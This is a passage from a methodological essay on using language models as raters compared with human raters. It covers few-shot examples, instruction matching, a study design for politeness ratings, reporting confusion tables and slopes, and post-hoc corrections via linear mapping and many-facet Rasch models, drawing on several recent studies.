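The prompt also included a note that answers use the whole scale, including the middle. The last example is a problem because it closely resembles the statements about wanting to harm others. If the pre-trained model tended to repeat the last example's rating, as GPT-3 did in film-review tests, it would have rated these statements low.

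The examples could not have affected the main comparison with people, which used only instruction-trained models prompted without examples. These models attributed less malice to the doctor than people did. The examples could have distorted a second comparison, which tested whether instruction training makes a model hide malicious motives that it represents internally. If the examples lowered the pre-trained version's ratings, that version would have appeared to hide such motives too. Part of this effect would have cancelled out, because the researchers compared each version's ratings with its own ratings of texts that stated a motive, collected with the same prompt.

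Before the main experiment, Wu and Shi tested three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one asking for a single number, and one with the four examples. For each version, they chose the prompt that best separated a story with a stated malicious motive from one with a stated kind motive. They used one simulated respondent and one version of the story for this check, and did not vary the examples.

The second comparison failed for another reason. In the full experiment, the pre-trained version's average ratings differed by only about half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points for the instruction-trained version. Wu and Shi therefore called the comparison uninformative. The pre-trained version could use the scale for simple facts, rating the statement that the doctor is a physician 5.48 and the statement that he is a fish 2.30,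 but examples at levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 were not enough to make it do the same for motives.

### Identical instructions or equal understanding?

One view is that people and models should get identical instructions, since any difference in instructions could explain a difference in ratings. If people get several pages of instructions about tone and GPT-4 gets one sentence, their ratings may differ because of how each assesses tone or just because of how each interprets the task.

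The opposing view is that each rater should get what it needs to understand the task, because the same instructions can tell one rater more than another. A pre-trained model may continue the text instead of giving a number unless examples show it the format. ChatGPT sometimes stopped following its instructions in long sessions, which is one reason Qiu and colleagues gave it one test sentence at a time.

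The weakness of this second view is that the researcher decides what each rater needs. Huang and colleagues added the page about a common mistake after people in a pilot misunderstood the task. People asked for an apologetic sentence wrote, for example, "He felt apologetic", which describes the tone instead of using it. GPT-4's prompt did not include that page. A researcher could equally keep improving a model's prompt until the model's ratings look human, but give people only the first draft of their instructions.

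Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested how people and models respond to the same changes in wording. People recruited online and five open models rated how offensive texts were and classified the emotions in other texts. Each task had ten versions of the instructions. Ten people rated each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version per task. Each model gave 100 answers per text and version.

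People reacted to some of the changes. In the offensiveness task, their answers changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels, changed the number or intensity of the labels, added definitions, or asked for a confidence score. In the emotion task, an instruction to be careful changed people's answers significantly, but the same instruction hardly affected the models.

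Li and colleagues also report that people and models gave more similar answers when both had the same version of the instructions. They measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ. The effect is small: averaged over all five models and ten versions, the published divergences are 0.564 with matching instructions and 0.569 with different ones for offensiveness, and 0.500 and 0.507 for emotions.

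Matching mattered more when the set of labels changed. The average divergence was 0.58 when the models had a different number of offensiveness labels and people had the original ones, and 0.56 when both had the new labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

These results suggest that researchers should first give the model and the human raters the same information about the scale, including its levels, labels, definitions and example ratings. Instructions for entering a rating, such as how to move a slider or reply with a single digit, can differ because they do not help anyone decide which rating to give. Researchers who are unsure whether a difference matters can run the model with both versions.

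### A design that varies the examples

Suppose a researcher wants to know how examples change the way people and a model rate the politeness of short emails from 1 to 5. A first panel of people rates several hundred emails. The researcher picks 105 examples from the emails on which most of the panel agree, then picks 50 other emails for a pilot and 200 for the test. No email is in more than one of these sets, because a model could copy the rating of an example that reappears in the test.

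All but the first of the six conditions contain 20 examples, so that the number of examples stays fixed while the levels they cover vary.

| Condition | Levels shown | Examples per level | Average example rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | none | 0 | none |
| Ends only | 1, 5 | 10 | 3 |
| All levels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Without level 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Without level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
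| Without level 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last three conditions are a short version of the experiment that leaves out each level in turn. Leaving out both a 1 and a 5 helps separate the effect of a missing level from the effect of a higher or lower average.

The 105 examples form three sets of 35, each with ten emails at each of levels 1 and 5 and five at each of the other levels. Every condition with examples uses all three sets, each in two random orders. This gives 30 prompts with examples and one without. At one call per email, the test takes 6,200 calls per model. If the results differ more between the three sets than between the conditions, the choice of emails matters more than the choice of levels.

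People get the same 20 examples as the model, with the same ratings and in the same orders. Each person sees only one condition, because examples from one condition could affect their ratings in the next. If ten people rate each email in each condition and each person rates 20 emails, the study needs 600 people. Li and colleagues paid £9 an hour plus about a third in fees. At that rate, ten minutes from each person would cost about £1,200 in total.

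One remaining difference is that people rate emails in a series, while the model rates each one separately. Separate calls avoid the batch effects that LLM judges show, but people remember the previous email, so each person should get the emails in a random order. In a second run, the model can rate the same 20 emails in a series, using one person's order, to show how much of any difference comes from rating in a series. If people get practice emails, the model's prompt should contain the same emails without ratings.

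The researcher uses the 50 pilot emails to settle the wording, the temperature, the method of reading off a rating and the analysis, then keeps them fixed. Wu and Shi did much of this. They registered their analysis in advance, froze the code and ran the experiment again with new simulated respondents. The results hardly changed, but this was an easier test than using new emails would be, because the story stayed the same and the respondents' descriptions had little influence on the ratings.

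The effect of examples on the use of level k is then

effect(k) = (model's use with all levels shown − model's use with no examples) − (people's use with all levels shown − people's use with no examples)

For example, the model might rate 8% of the emails a 5 without examples and 20% with them, while people go from 22% to 25%. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Without the human ratings, the researcher might attribute all 12 points to something peculiar to the model.

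### What to report

The most important result is how often people and the model gave each level in each condition. The researcher should count individual human ratings rather than averages, and report the model's most likely ratings separately from its probability-weighted ratings.

A table with one row for each human level and one column for each model level shows where the errors are. A model with 60% accuracy overall might have 80% accuracy at level 3 and 10% at level 5. If the test emails are spread evenly over the levels but real emails are not, the researcher should weight each row by how common its level is in practice.

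The slope of the model's ratings on people's ratings needs a human benchmark. The researcher can take out one person at a time and calculate the slope of that person's ratings on the average of the others, then do the same for the model's ratings using the same average. Noise in that average lowers both slopes by the same factor. If people have an average slope of 0.9 and the model has 0.85, the model hardly compresses the scale more than a person does. If the model's slope were 0.5, the standard deviations would help show whether the cause was compression or inaccuracy.

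Agreement between people is also worth reporting, but a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person gives an email a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. Two people then give the same rating 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the more common rating, 5, matches a person 60% of the time.

### Correcting the ratings with a table

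A researcher can also correct the ratings afterwards instead of changing the prompt. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) propose a linear mapping for this in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. The method needs some items that both the model and people have rated, but not the model's probabilities.

Each model rating becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column of the level given. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The rows for all training items form a matrix Z, and the human ratings form a matrix Y in the same way. The mapping W is the solution of a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients:

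W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is 0.000001, just large enough to avoid dividing by zero. Because each row contains a single 1, the formula reduces to counting:

W(k, j) = n(k, j) / (n(k) + λ)

where n(k) is the number of training items that the model rated k, and n(k, j) is the number of those that people rated j. The corrected rating for a model's k is the level j with the largest W(k, j). The method therefore replaces each model rating with the human rating that most often went with it.

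Suppose the model gave 100 training items a 4, and people gave 20 of them a 3, 30 a 4 and 50 a 5. The row for level 4 is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and every 4 becomes a 5.

van den Burg and colleagues tested the mapping on 29 tasks with Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, usually with 100 training items. One task was to rate translations from 0 to 6, where the models mostly gave high ratings and avoided the lowest levels, while people used more of the scale. The table shows how often the models' ratings matched people's before and after the correction on some of the tasks.

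| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries (SummEval) | 4.5% → 79.7% | 3.3% → 79.7% | 2.6% → 80.2% |
| Risk of medical questions | 39.7% → 85.0% | 43.2% → 85.3% | 21.1% → 85.2% |
| Type of medical response | 5.6% → 79.9% | 11.0% → 68.1% | 5.6% → 75.1% |
| Quality of translations | 19.5% → 26.7% | 17.6% → 25.1% | 17.2% → 23.8% |
| Fluency of summaries (Newsroom) | 28.0% → 25.9% | 20.3% → 24.0% | 30.7% → 29.8% |

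The researchers report that agreement increased by 142% on average, but this figure depends heavily on a few tasks with very low starting values. Llama's average increase was 167%, and more than half of that came from fluency alone, where agreement rose from 2.6% to 80.2%. Claude's median gain over the 29 tasks was about 5 percentage points.

Some of the largest gains probably did not come from better judgment. On the first two tasks in the table, three quite different models ended up within one percentage point of each other. This would happen if the mapping turned nearly all of their ratings into the most common human answer. Such a mapping raises accuracy but leaves the model using fewer levels than before, so a researcher should also count the levels in use after applying it.

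The mapping usually worked better than examples. When van den Burg and colleagues put one example per level in the prompt instead, average agreement rose by about 1% for Claude and Mixtral and fell by 1.4% for Llama. The results varied a great deal between tasks. On SummEval fluency, examples raised Claude's agreement from 4.5% to 35.6%. The mapping also used more data, usually 100 rated items, while the prompt had one for each level.

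### Separating severity from the use of levels

A model can give few 5s because it is strict or because it stays near the middle of the scale. Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separate these two explanations. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a version called the many-facet Rasch model to study ratings of hate speech:

log(p(k) / p(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

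The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives level k instead of the level below it. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, α is the rater's severity and τ(k) is the threshold for level k.

The following invented example has three levels and a question with δ = 0. The mild comment has θ = −1 and the hateful one has θ = 1.

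| Rater | α | τ(2), τ(3) | Average rating, mild comment | Average rating, hateful comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | −1, 1 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Severe | 1 | −1, 1 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Stays near the middle | 0 | −2.5, 2.5 | 1.85 | 2.15 |

Severity lowers both ratings. Wider thresholds raise the low rating and lower the high one, which is central compression.

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine models answered the same questions with the original wording. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did, which here counts as being less severe. Among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (r = 0.52).

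But a single severity value does not fully describe a model. All nine models were more lenient than their general severity predicted on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, and generally stricter on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the extreme questions more literally than people did.

The thresholds for these three questions were also out of order. If the threshold for level 4 is lower than the one for level 3, for example, level 3 is never the most likely rating, however hateful the comment is. If the thresholds described the model exactly, a researcher who recorded only its most likely rating would never see level 3. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so agreement did not reveal the problem. People had similar trouble with the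 genocide question, and the creators of the collection had merged its five levels into two.

The study estimated one set of thresholds per question, shared by all nine models, so it can show that the models as a group used the levels oddly but not which models did. To find out, a researcher would give each model its own thresholds, replacing τ(k) with τ(j, k) for model j. Estimating these takes many more ratings, especially at the levels that a model rarely gives.

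Question order also changed severity. When the researchers put the genocide question first and the mildest question last, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next higher level fell by almost half. To compare models with people, both would need to get the questions in the same order.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model separately to ratings from eight people and from 17 small open language models. Both groups had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each group as a whole used all five levels, though not equally often. An individual model could still have left out a level, such as 1, that other models used.

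Cong and colleagues estimated the quality of the summaries from human ratings and from model ratings, accounting for severity and thresholds. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 when they included only the three expert raters and the seven largest models.

They then measured how far the ratings still were from what the fitted model expected:

difficulty = average over raters of |actual rating − expected rating|

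People and models hardly agreed on which cases were difficult in this sense. The correlation was 0.09, both between the full groups and between the experts and the larger models. Consistency with the source article was harder for the models than for people, while coherence was harder for people. Correcting for severity and thresholds cannot remove such differences, because they vary from one summary to the next.

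### Items with the same rating

Neither method can separate items to which the model gave the same rating. In the example above, the mapping changed all 100 ratings of 4 to 5. Half of these are now correct, but the items that people rated 3 still have the same rating as those they rated 5. A mapping therefore cannot increase the number of different ratings.

One could restore the human distribution by randomly changing 20 of the 100 ratings to 3, 30 to 4 and 50 to 5. But only about 38% of the ratings would then be correct (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5²), compared with 50% if all were 5s. A realistic distribution after a correction is therefore no evidence that the model can tell the items apart.

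A Rasch model has the same limit. When the same raters have answered the same questions about every item, its estimate of θ depends only on the sum of an item's ratings. A language model that gives every item a 4 adds 4 to every sum, so any differences between the items come from the other raters. If the Rasch model includes separate thresholds for the language model, there are no ratings from which to estimate its threshold between a 1 and a 2.

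More information has to come from the model. Two items with the same most likely rating may still have different weighted ratings, and a mapping from weighted ratings to human ratings could use that difference. If the model's rating probabilities are also the same for both items, the researcher has to change what the model reads or rates, for example by adding examples on both sides of the boundary between a 4 and a 5, or by asking it to compare the two items directly.
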